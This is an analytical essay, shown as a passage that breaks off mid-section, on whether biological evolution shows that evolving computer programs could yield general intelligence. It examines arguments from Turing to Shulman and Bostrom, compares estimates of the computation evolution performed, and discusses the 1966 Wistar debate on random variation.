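# Does biological evolution show that blind evolution of computer programs could produce general intelligence?

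## The argument and the claims it depends on

Biological evolution is the change of inherited traits in a population over generations. On Earth, it produced animals that can do mathematics and build computers, without a designer, over roughly four billion years. Since the middle of the twentieth century, computer scientists and philosophers have treated that history as evidence about artificial intelligence. The evolutionary argument for human-level AI is that if a process without foresight could produce human intelligence, people should be able to produce something comparable, perhaps by letting computer programs evolve. "Human-level", like "general intelligence", refers to ability that matches people's in virtually every domain they care about, not just in one skill such as chess.

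People use the argument to make different claims. Some are about what engineers can design, and others are about what a computer could find by copying programs with errors and keeping some of the copies. The most ambitious claim is that variation and selection could produce generally intelligent programs without anyone guiding the process, and it needs support that the others don't.

### How code can evolve

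Evolution requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ), but it doesn't require cells.

Suppose a program consists of four instructions, which a computer applies in order to a number x. Each instruction is "add one", "subtract one", "double" or "do nothing". An experimenter wants a program that returns 4x + 3. She runs each candidate on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, where the right answers are 7, 11 and 15, and adds up the errors. The first program happens to be "do nothing, do nothing, double, add one". It computes 2x + 1, and its errors total 18. The computer makes many copies and changes one instruction at random in each. One copy becomes "do nothing, double, double, add one", which computes 4x + 1. Its errors total 6, so the computer keeps it, discards the worse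 programs and starts copying again.

Progress stalls here because none of the twelve programs that differ from the new one by a single instruction has a smaller error. But one ties with it at 6: add one, double, double, add one. If the experimenter's rule lets ties survive, the last instruction in a copy of that program can change to "subtract one". The resulting program, which nobody wrote, computes 4(x + 1) − 1 = 4x + 3.

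A procedure like this, which repeatedly varies a population of candidates and selects among them, is an evolutionary algorithm. The scoring rule is its fitness function, and the mapping from every possible program to its score is the fitness landscape. The stall and the lucky tie are features of that landscape. There are only 256 programs with four instructions, so the computer could have tried them all. But there are about 10^60 with a hundred instructions, which is far too many to try, so success depends on whether small changes lead from bad programs to good ones through intermediates that survive.

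### With a goal and without one

The experimenter in that example chose the target, the score and the kinds of change the computer tried, so the search was directed. In unguided evolution, only survival and copying determine what persists. An experimenter can set this up by removing the score and giving each program instructions that copy its own code into a shared memory, making it a self-replicating program. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and as the memory fills, new programs overwrite old ones. The programs that copy themselves fastest, or best resist being overwritten, become common.

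In such a memory, a program that can compute 4x + 3 has no advantage. The arithmetic takes time, so a descendant that loses it will copy itself faster. For arithmetic to spread, something in the surroundings has to give an advantage to programs that do it. The experimenter could arrange this by granting extra processor time to programs that give right answers, but she would then be setting a goal again.

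Writers on AI use "evolution" for both blind and directed processes. A table in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which applies an evolutionary framework to AI agents, pairs differential reproductive success in biology with "evaluation-guided selection among candidate models or agents". Developers who test variants and keep the best are using variation and selection, but in a directed search. Anyone who followed the computer scientist Jeff Clune's plan for algorithms that generate AI would also be running a directed search. Among biologists, the closest equivalent to this distinction is in *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk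 thresholds* (2026), found the division useful but objected that it lacks measurable thresholds. Mixed cases seem likely. For example, a company might choose which agent to release, while users and other software determine which copies of it multiply.

### Turing, Moravec and Chalmers

In 1948 Alan Turing described evolution as a search for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion, and compared it with the searching that goes on in thought. In 1950 he estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might write out an adult mind by hand in fifty years. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, and finding a good child program by trial. The structure of the child machine would correspond to hereditary material and changes in it to mutations, while the experimenter's judgment would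 take the place of natural selection.

Turing hoped that the search he proposed would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter could measure it faster. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also think of a change that would fix it, whereas evolution depends on random changes. Both improvements require someone to direct the search. Turing treated evolution more as a model for his method than as proof that the method would work.

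The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, treated evolution as proof. He argued that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the living world either, so when we do find something there, designing its equal "is not an impossibly difficult task". He compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone managed it, and once engines delivered enough power for their weight, aircraft outdid animals within a few decades. Moravec thought that AI still lacked the computing power it needed. He estimated that the computers of his day were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system and expected the gap to close in ten years.

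A reader of what appears to be an earlier draft was unpersuaded. The file containing *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is marked JMC, which fits John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. The comments first argue that current ideas might not yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. This matches the view of McCarthy, his adviser, that Moravec (2004) later recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, which was that existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The comments also say that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", but this answers a narrower claim, that neural nets must be a good design because animals have them. It doesn't weaken the main inference, from what evolved to what people can design. A counterexample to that inference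 would have to be something that evolution could reach and engineers cannot, because evolution had time, numbers or luck that engineers lack.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a doubter of powered flight points out that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The doubter suggests that builders may have to copy the method, evolving a large population of flying machines and adjusting the blueprints after each round of crashes. Engineers built aeroplanes without doing this. They borrowed the fact that flight was possible, but very little of the process that had produced it. The analogy therefore supports the claim that people can build intelligence, but not the claim that evolving code will produce it.

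The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed. The argument for premise 2 is that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster. Chalmers noted that someone could resist by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, depended on an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He added the words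 "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to rule out some of these objections.

The insertion makes premise 1 harder to establish, because Chalmers counts extraordinary luck among the things that the new wording excludes. The premise is now that humans evolved without such luck. Our own existence is weak evidence for this, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence did arise. The argument is also not specific to one method. Chalmers named artificial evolution as one of several routes, alongside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming, and doubted only direct programming.

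### Two arguments with a common start

The fullest analysis is by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, who noticed that people were running two arguments together. Both begin with the same pair of premises:

- (1) Evolution produced human intelligence.
- (2) If it did, then intelligence of that kind is "non-hard" for an evolutionary process to reach.

The argument from problem difficulty goes on:

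- (3a) If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce human-level machine intelligence.
- (4a) If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
- Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces (3a) and (4a) with a premise about computing:

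- (3b) Before long, people will be able to run evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much optimisation as natural selection carried out in the relevant part of our past.
- Therefore people will before long be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom call intelligence "non-hard" in a world where simple, easily discovered algorithms for it are plentiful, so a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life in that world also develop human-level intelligence. In the contrasting world, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path exists, and perhaps one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

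That definition ties a claim about the fitness landscape to a claim about planets, but one can be true without the other. Intelligence might be rare in the universe because cells with nuclei are rare, even if the path from a worm's nervous system to a human brain is easy. A programmer could then ignore most of the difficulty, since software does not need cells. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about the computation required, noting that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry of cellular energy again. The argument for AI therefore needs only the parts of evolutionary history that an engineer cannot skip to be non-hard, and which parts those are is open to dispute.

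Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge a weakness in the engineering premise, (3a). It requires some optimism about how clever AI researchers are, and that optimism has to come from outside the argument. The premise fails if there is too little optimism, but with enough of it the appeal to evolution becomes superfluous, because researchers that good would solve the problem even if blind search could not. The premise is therefore useful only to someone in between, who trusts engineers to match a search that was not especially lucky but not to solve an arbitrarily hard problem. That is a reasonable position, but it is about engineers, and the conclusion can come true without any code evolving. If a laboratory builds human-level AI by some other method, the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty is correct, but the argument from evolutionary algorithms is neither strengthened nor weakened.

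### What evolution without a goal adds

Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is about evolving code, and it assumes that people guide the evolution. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the search needs a fitness function, and they let people design it. Much of their hope that the search could be computationally feasible depends on this. Natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. It also acts on traits that have nothing to do with thinking, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck where every small change reduces fitness. An engineer could instead select for abstract reasoning directly, using a series of increasingly hard tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such improvements would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude (factors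 of ten) or twenty-five, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough, given how much computation evolution appears to have used.

Without the designed score, most of the savings in computation disappear, since they came from knowing what to select for. The argument also has a gap, because premise (3b) specifies an equal amount of optimisation but not what that optimisation favours. A billion years of selection for fast copying may produce programs that copy themselves superbly and do nothing else. The unguided version therefore needs an additional premise, roughly that people can build and run a digital environment in which survival and copying alone keep favouring more general problem-solving until some programs reach human level.

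The best support for the premise is that intelligence evolved on Earth with no experimenter and no score. But this one case does not show which features of the environment mattered. Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection may not favour intelligence even where being clever benefits an animal, because brains use energy and slow down maturation, and because an animal likely to die young gains little from learning. If most natural environments do not select for intelligence, we can't presume that an arbitrary block of computer memory will.

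The defender can fall back on simulation. If a computer can in principle simulate physics as closely as we like, it can simulate an Earth, and what evolves there is code. Anyone who accepts this accepts that unguided evolution of code could produce general intelligence. But as Shulman and Bostrom say, insisting on complete microphysical accuracy would push the computing requirement to "utterly infeasible proportions". A simpler world would need less computation, but each simplification leaves less reason to think that what happened on Earth would happen there. The defender needs a world simple enough to run and detailed enough for the precedent of Earth to apply, and that precedent doesn't show how to find one.

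### Possible, likely, affordable

People easily confuse three claims about producing general intelligence by blind evolution. For a given environment, population size and length of run, let p be the probability that one run produces general intelligence, and let c be the cost of that run. The result is possible if p is above zero. It is likely on a given run if p is high, say above one half. If people repeat independent runs until one succeeds, the expected number of runs is 1/p and the expected total cost is c/p. The result is affordable if they can pay that total.

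Human evolution is an existence proof, a known case showing that something can happen. For conditions like Earth's it establishes that p is above zero, and by itself it establishes nothing more. A p of one in a thousand would multiply the bill by a thousand. A p of one in 10^1000 would put the result out of reach however cheap a run became. This is why Shulman and Bostrom warn that if premise (2) is false, the computing requirement in (3b) could rise by many more orders of magnitude, since one might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success. Different evidence bears on each premise:

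| Premise | What it mainly concerns | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Evolution produced human intelligence | Possible | The biological record |
| (2) Doing so was non-hard | Likely | The timing of major steps in the history of life, traits that evolved more than once, theory of what selection can find, reasoning about selection effects |
| (3a) Engineers can match a non-hard search | Likely and affordable, by any method | The record of AI research |
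| (3b) Computers can repeat the optimisation | Affordable | Estimates of evolution's computation, hardware trends, the efficiency of directed search |
| Unguided version: a digital world without a score keeps favouring general intelligence | All three, for worlds people can run | Experiments with self-replicating programs, work on rich environments |

A failed experiment counts against some of these claims more than others. If a population of self-replicating programs stops producing anything new after a few weeks on one machine, that is little reason to conclude that p is zero, because the run was tiny compared with the history of life. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a run of that size and kind is enough. If larger and richer runs keep stalling in the same way, it becomes harder to believe that they only need more computing power.

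## How much computation biological evolution performed

Anyone who wants to repeat evolution on a computer needs to know how much computation a run on the scale of life's history would take. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs each second. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so mistaking the FLOP/s needed to finish a run in one year for the total FLOP in that run gives an error of more than seven orders of magnitude.

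Because animals don't do floating-point arithmetic, every estimate of evolution's computation in FLOP has to assume how many computer operations are equivalent to something biological, such as a neuron or a joule of sunlight. This assumption affects the estimate more than the number of animals does.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive today. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 insect neurons. They then multiply by ten to account for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add little to this total, because before farming there were fewer than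 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, which is less than one ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take three or four orders of magnitude more than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats groups of neurons as units might take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

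Shulman and Bostrom then estimate how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of this in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life did, so the required speed is 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron. They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end is right, since the most detailed models need about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, but the lower end doesn't follow from their inputs. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the lowest figure they mention, the result is 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the 10^31 they give.

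The printed figure is probably a slip, because 10^34 fits better with another of Shulman and Bostrom's claims. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom say that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. But a century at that pace would add fifteen orders of magnitude and reach 10^31 FLOP/s, which is the bottom of the printed range and a thousandth of 10^34.

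Multiplying the corrected speeds by the number of seconds in a year gives between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. (The lower speed as printed would have given 3 × 10^38.) The spread of ten orders of magnitude comes entirely from the choice of neuron model. Shulman and Bostrom hold everything else fixed, including the number of insects and the number of neurons in each, so the real uncertainty is wider.

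### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several biological quantities as guides to how much computation it might take to train such a system. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation, which multiplies three numbers:

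- **Time.** Animals split from their nearest relatives about 600 million years ago, and almost all animals have neurons. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.
- **Population.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a phylum of small worms, are alive at any moment. Cotra takes 10^21.
- **Computation per animal.** Cotra assumes that a nematode's nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s.

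Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Because the aim is to explain human intelligence, Cotra checked the assumption that a worm is the typical animal against the computation performed by human brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the figure for nematodes. But the human population has been tiny for most of history, whereas animals with very small nervous systems have probably always been about as numerous as they are now, so small animals account for most of the computation over the whole period.

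Cotra's anchor is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is partly a coincidence, because two differences between the estimates nearly cancel. The best-studied nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons. If that is typical, Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each performing about 33 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons and, at their lowest setting, about a thirtieth of the computation in each. Combining their neuron count with Cotra's rate per neuron would give 10^43 FLOP.

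The weakest input is the estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the estimates for the human brain in Joe Carlsmith's review range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a spread of nearly ten orders of magnitude. Given that spread, there is little reason to trust the worm estimate to within a factor of ten.

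The total also depends on whose computation is counted. Our ancestors split from those of nematodes more than half a billion years ago, and no nematode since then has been an ancestor of ours. Cotra's total is therefore far too high as a measure of the computation in the human lineage. It makes more sense as a measure of the computation in all lineages, on the view that evolution searched many of them in parallel and any might have reached intelligence. A single lineage can involve much less computation. A population of fewer than 10^7 people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each for 300,000 years, performed less than 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total. But that period began with brains already close to ours, so the lower figure is relevant only to someone who already has a program at that level.

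Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. The estimates Cotra trusted more start from the size of the human brain and extrapolate from how neural networks train. Their medians range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

### Ceilings from sunlight

Brains run on energy that comes almost entirely from the Sun, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Ege Erdil used this to calculate an upper limit on evolution's computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation.

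The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. Erdil began with a temperature of 3 K, at which erasing a bit costs 3 × 10^-23 joules, so that the year's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures. He then made four reductions:

- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 K;
- two or three because a single FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
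- four or five because real physical systems work far less efficiently than the limit allows;
- two or three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution.

Together, these reduce the estimate by ten to thirteen orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

This ceiling is less firm than a purely physical limit, because its last two reductions are guesses about how wasteful life is. Without them it would be between 10^51 and 10^52 FLOP. Even so, animals can't have computed as much as Shulman and Bostrom's highest total from neuron counts, 4 × 10^51 FLOP. That would have required at least a quarter of all the sunlight the Earth took in over a billion years, with every joule used at the theoretical limit. The figure makes sense only as the computation needed to imitate neurons in great detail on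 a machine built for something else. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a limit on what nature computed is not a limit on what a rerun would require.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to lower the upper bound by replacing Landauer's limit with the energy efficiency of people. One version divides the power that a human brain uses by the FLOP/s it performs, which gives joules per FLOP. The other, which they call the caloric approach, counts all the energy a person eats in a day, so the figure for each operation includes a share of the energy that runs the rest of the body. They then assume that all the energy the Earth absorbed in a billion years powered computation at that efficiency. Most sunlight never reaches a nervous system, so they regard the results as conservative upper bounds. They report 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain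 version and 2 × 10^40 for the caloric one, both a little below Cotra's anchor.

Both figures look far too low for the method. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the brain version should give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, three million times the reported figure. Using 100 watts for the whole body gives 4 × 10^46. Even the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, 10^12 FLOP/s, gives 2 × 10^44 with the brain's 20 watts. The write-up describes no step that would remove the difference, though the spreadsheet behind it may contain one. Ahuja and Schmidt also posted their summary as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. Until someone explains the gap, the two revised figures are a poor reason to lower the ceiling.

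Erdil's figure is more plausible. If all the sunlight, used with brain-like efficiency, would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, then Erdil's allowance for energy that doesn't contribute to evolution reduces the total to between 10^44 and 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's anchor is well below that. At the efficiency of a human brain, 10^25 FLOP/s would require about 2 × 10^11 watts, or two millionths of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

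### Creatures and genomes

Some estimates count organisms rather than computation. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Eric Baum very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed. The lower figure can't include microbes, since 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without nuclei) are alive today. If that many cells had replaced themselves just once a year for four billion years, the total would be about 2 × 10^40.

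Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force, and a count of creatures is the right measure for that purpose. A language with four instructions allows roughly 10^60 programs that are a hundred instructions long, and even 10^40 trials would cover only about one in 10^20 of them.

Converting a number of creatures into FLOP requires an estimate of the computation needed to test each one. Suppose a nematode lives for three weeks, or about 2 × 10^6 seconds. At 10^4 FLOP/s, its nervous system performs 2 × 10^10 FLOP in a lifetime, so the evolution anchor corresponds to about 5 × 10^30 worm lives. If an experimenter could judge each worm from one second of behaviour, the same number of trials would take 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The FLOP total therefore depends on how long each trial lasts and how much computation it uses per second, as well as on how many chances selection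 had.

Estimates based on DNA count a different kind of operation. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) put the DNA in all living things at about 5 × 10^37 bases, the chemical letters of the genome. They multiplied this by 30 bases a second, a typical speed for transcription (copying DNA into RNA), and got a potential processing speed of about 10^39 nucleotide operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that would make 10^55 operations, fourteen orders of magnitude more than the evolution anchor.

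The figure of 10^39 operations a second is only a potential rate, because it assumes that cells read every base all the time. If each operation erased one bit at Landauer's limit, that rate would need more than twenty times the power that the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Most of the DNA also belongs to plants and microbes, which have no neurons. Transcription mainly keeps a cell running, and a programmer who evolves software doesn't need to reproduce that chemistry. A bacterium that transcribes a gene a thousand times is still one trial for natural selection. The DNA total is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence, even though it seems to be the most direct measure of genetic activity.

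### Work an engineer could skip

Nobody trying to evolve an intelligent program would want to faithfully rerun every nervous system that ever existed. An obvious way to reduce the computation is to start late and skip the evolution of the cell's energy supply, which may have used up much of the selection in Earth's history. But estimates based on neurons already leave that period out, so skipping it does not lower them further. Some of that period may also not be possible to skip. Shulman and Bostrom cite Baum's view that the organisation of the genome, which is older than neurons, gave evolution a valuable way of representing designs. If Baum is right, an engineer who started later would have to supply an equally good encoding for programs.

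Tests that need less computation could save more. Scoring the candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a test of competence could take far fewer operations than an animal's brain performs in its lifetime. Cutting three weeks to one second, as in the worm example, saves a factor of about two million. But a one-second test can't reward an ability whose benefits take a week to appear. Learning is such an ability, so tests that select for general intelligence may need to be relatively long.

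Natural selection also wastes effort on irrelevant traits and on mutations that have always been lethal. Where intelligence brings only a small net advantage, a useful change spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that builds on it. Natural selection also doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. An engineer's program could learn which changes are hopeless and stop trying them. Avoiding all lethal mutations would cut the number to test by a factor of ten if nine in ten are lethal, and by a factor of a thousand if 999 in a thousand are.

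Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the shortcuts would together reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The individual savings can't simply be added up, because they overlap. For example, avoiding lethal mutations saves little computation if each test already stops when the candidate dies. No one has measured what share of past selection favoured intelligence, either. A more basic problem is that each shortcut works only if the part of evolution it leaves out did not matter, and the only sure way to find out is to run the shortened version.

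A saving of five orders of magnitude would reduce the evolution anchor from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, a saving of ten would reduce it to 10^31, and a saving of twenty-five would reduce it to 10^16. A laptop running at 10^12 FLOP/s would finish 10^16 FLOP in under three hours. Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms with far more computation than that and have not produced general intelligence, so nobody yet knows how to save twenty-five orders of magnitude from a starting point of 10^41. The same saving from 4 × 10^51 would still leave 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

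Most of these reductions don't apply to unguided evolution. The experimenter can still start with a program that already copies itself, and can keep the programs small and short-lived, but the computation required is closer to the full totals than to the reduced ones.

### The distance from today's training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often keep such figures private, so Epoch AI estimates many of them from hardware, running time or test scores. When it tested the test-score method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too small an error to matter in a comparison with evolution.

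A larger run may have gone unreported, but recent disclosures don't suggest that every leading model needs one. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply there that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would narrow the gap by one order of magnitude.

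With Grok 4 as the yardstick, the evolution anchor is 10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14 times as large, a gap of a little over fourteen orders of magnitude. Cotra's worms perform 10^25 FLOP every second, so they would get through the equivalent of Grok 4's training in fifty seconds. The other estimates compare as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of the largest known training run |
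|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the efficiency of a human body, as reported | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Sunlight at the efficiency of a human brain, as reported | 6 × 10^40 | 10^14 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 |
| 10^25 neurons, simple model | 3 × 10^44 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Sunlight with Erdil's reductions | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 10^25 neurons, Hodgkin-Huxley model | 4 × 10^47 | 8 × 10^20 |
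| 10^25 neurons, most detailed model | 4 × 10^51 | 8 × 10^24 |

These totals leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, or to repeat the run if the evolution of intelligence on Earth took unusual luck. They also aren't estimates of how much computation engineers would need if they used another method.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run would reach 10^41 FLOP about twenty years after Grok 4. The energy required makes this hard to believe. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the whole site could perform about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At full capacity, it would need more than four trillion years to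 perform 10^41 FLOP, and it would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 40,000 years.

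## What theory says selection can find, and how fast

Even 10^41 operations, the total in the evolution anchor, could find nothing if the fitness landscape gave the search no guidance. Suppose a program is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and only one string does anything useful. If every other string scores zero, the scores don't show where to look, and 10^41 trials have roughly one chance in 10^36 of finding the useful string. If each string instead earns a point for every digit that matches the useful one, a search that starts from a random string, flips one digit at a time and keeps the improvements will find it in about 1,400 trials.

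Life on Earth evidently evolved on a fitness landscape more favorable to selection than a flat one. Whether evolving programs would have such a landscape is a separate question, which people were already debating in 1966.

### Random changes to code

At two picnics in Geneva in the summer of 1965, four mathematicians and physicists told two biologists that they doubted Darwinian theory. The argument led to a symposium at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966, and the proceedings came out as *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967).

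Murray Eden, an electrical engineer at MIT, compared the number of possible proteins with the number that had ever existed. Proteins are chains of amino acids of twenty kinds, so there are about 10^325 possible chains of 250 amino acids. Eden estimated that no more than 10^52 protein molecules had ever existed. (His inputs give about 10^55, but the difference is negligible compared with 10^325.) So either useful proteins are very common, or regular paths lead from one to another, and Eden thought the evidence was against their being common. He didn't doubt that life had evolved, and called our being here "an existence theorem". He objected that random variation did not explain how evolution had found useful proteins.

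The geneticist Sewall Wright replied that the number of possibilities matters little if the search gets informative answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one object in a million, and about 1,080 could pick out one protein in 10^325. But the method works only if a partly correct guess gets a better answer than an entirely wrong one.

The French mathematician Marcel Schützenberger argued that mutations change genes as if they were text, while selection acts on bodies, and nothing guarantees that a small change in the text makes a small change in the body. He cited computer programs as evidence. If you alter a program's letters at random, he said, the chance of seeing what the new version computes is below one in 10^1000, because "it just jams". Even if some mechanism repaired the program so that it ran, he argued, its output would have no relation to the old output, so selection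 could not build on earlier improvements.

The biologists answered with examples from proteins. Richard Lewontin pointed out that a large proportion of single amino acid changes do not make an enzyme useless, and that often the enzyme still works, but best at a different acidity. Nils Barricelli said there was "absolutely no requirement that every step should be meaningful", since proteins can lose, gain or shift pieces and still do their job. When Schützenberger returned to his programs, the chairman, C. H. Waddington, told him that they were not interested in his computers.

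Barricelli was describing what biologists now call neutral mutations, which change the genome without changing fitness. They are common partly because the genetic code is redundant. About a quarter of the possible single-letter changes to a DNA triplet leave the amino acid unchanged, though Eden told the meeting that only about one in nine do. Neutral mutations let a population drift among equally fit genomes, each with different neighbours, until one of those neighbours is an improvement. The tie that rescued the search for 4x + 3 in the earlier example worked this way.

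Schützenberger's figure is wrong as a claim about all computer programs. All 256 programs in the four-instruction language run, and changing one instruction often gives a closely related function, as when 4x + 1 becomes 4x. Ordinary programming languages are much more brittle, since deleting one bracket can stop a program from running. Eden could fairly say that attempts to make computers learn by random variation had failed, as Richard Friedberg's had in the 1950s. But an experimenter can choose a language in which every string of instructions is a valid program.

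That choice deals with the jamming. It does less to address the worry that the new output will be unrelated to the old. The four-instruction language has no loops or jumps, and in a language that has them, one change can redirect everything that follows. Tolerance of errors also doesn't make all functions equally easy to reach. Twelve of the 256 programs compute 4x and only two compute 4x + 3, so blind variation finds the simpler function six times as often.

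Richard Levins argued at the symposium that evolution had shaped the relation between genes and bodies. Schützenberger thought this made the problem worse, since the helpful relation would also have to arise by chance. Schützenberger's objection works only if the relation had to appear all at once. A lineage whose genes tolerate slightly more errors leaves more working offspring, so selection can improve tolerance gradually.

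Fragility therefore counts against evolving code in ordinary languages, but not against biological evolution. An experimenter can avoid most of it by designing a tolerant language, but then a person has supplied something that evolution on Earth arrived at without a person's help. Rosenhouse (2022), in *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference*, rejects the mathematicians' challenges and describes their influence on later anti-evolutionist writing. But Schützenberger made one distinction that still holds. He said that showing that some path leads from A to B is different from showing that there is a reasonable chance of finding it.

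### How much selection can learn in a generation

Wright's guessing game suggests a way to measure the speed of evolution. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so we can ask how many bits selection supplies per generation.

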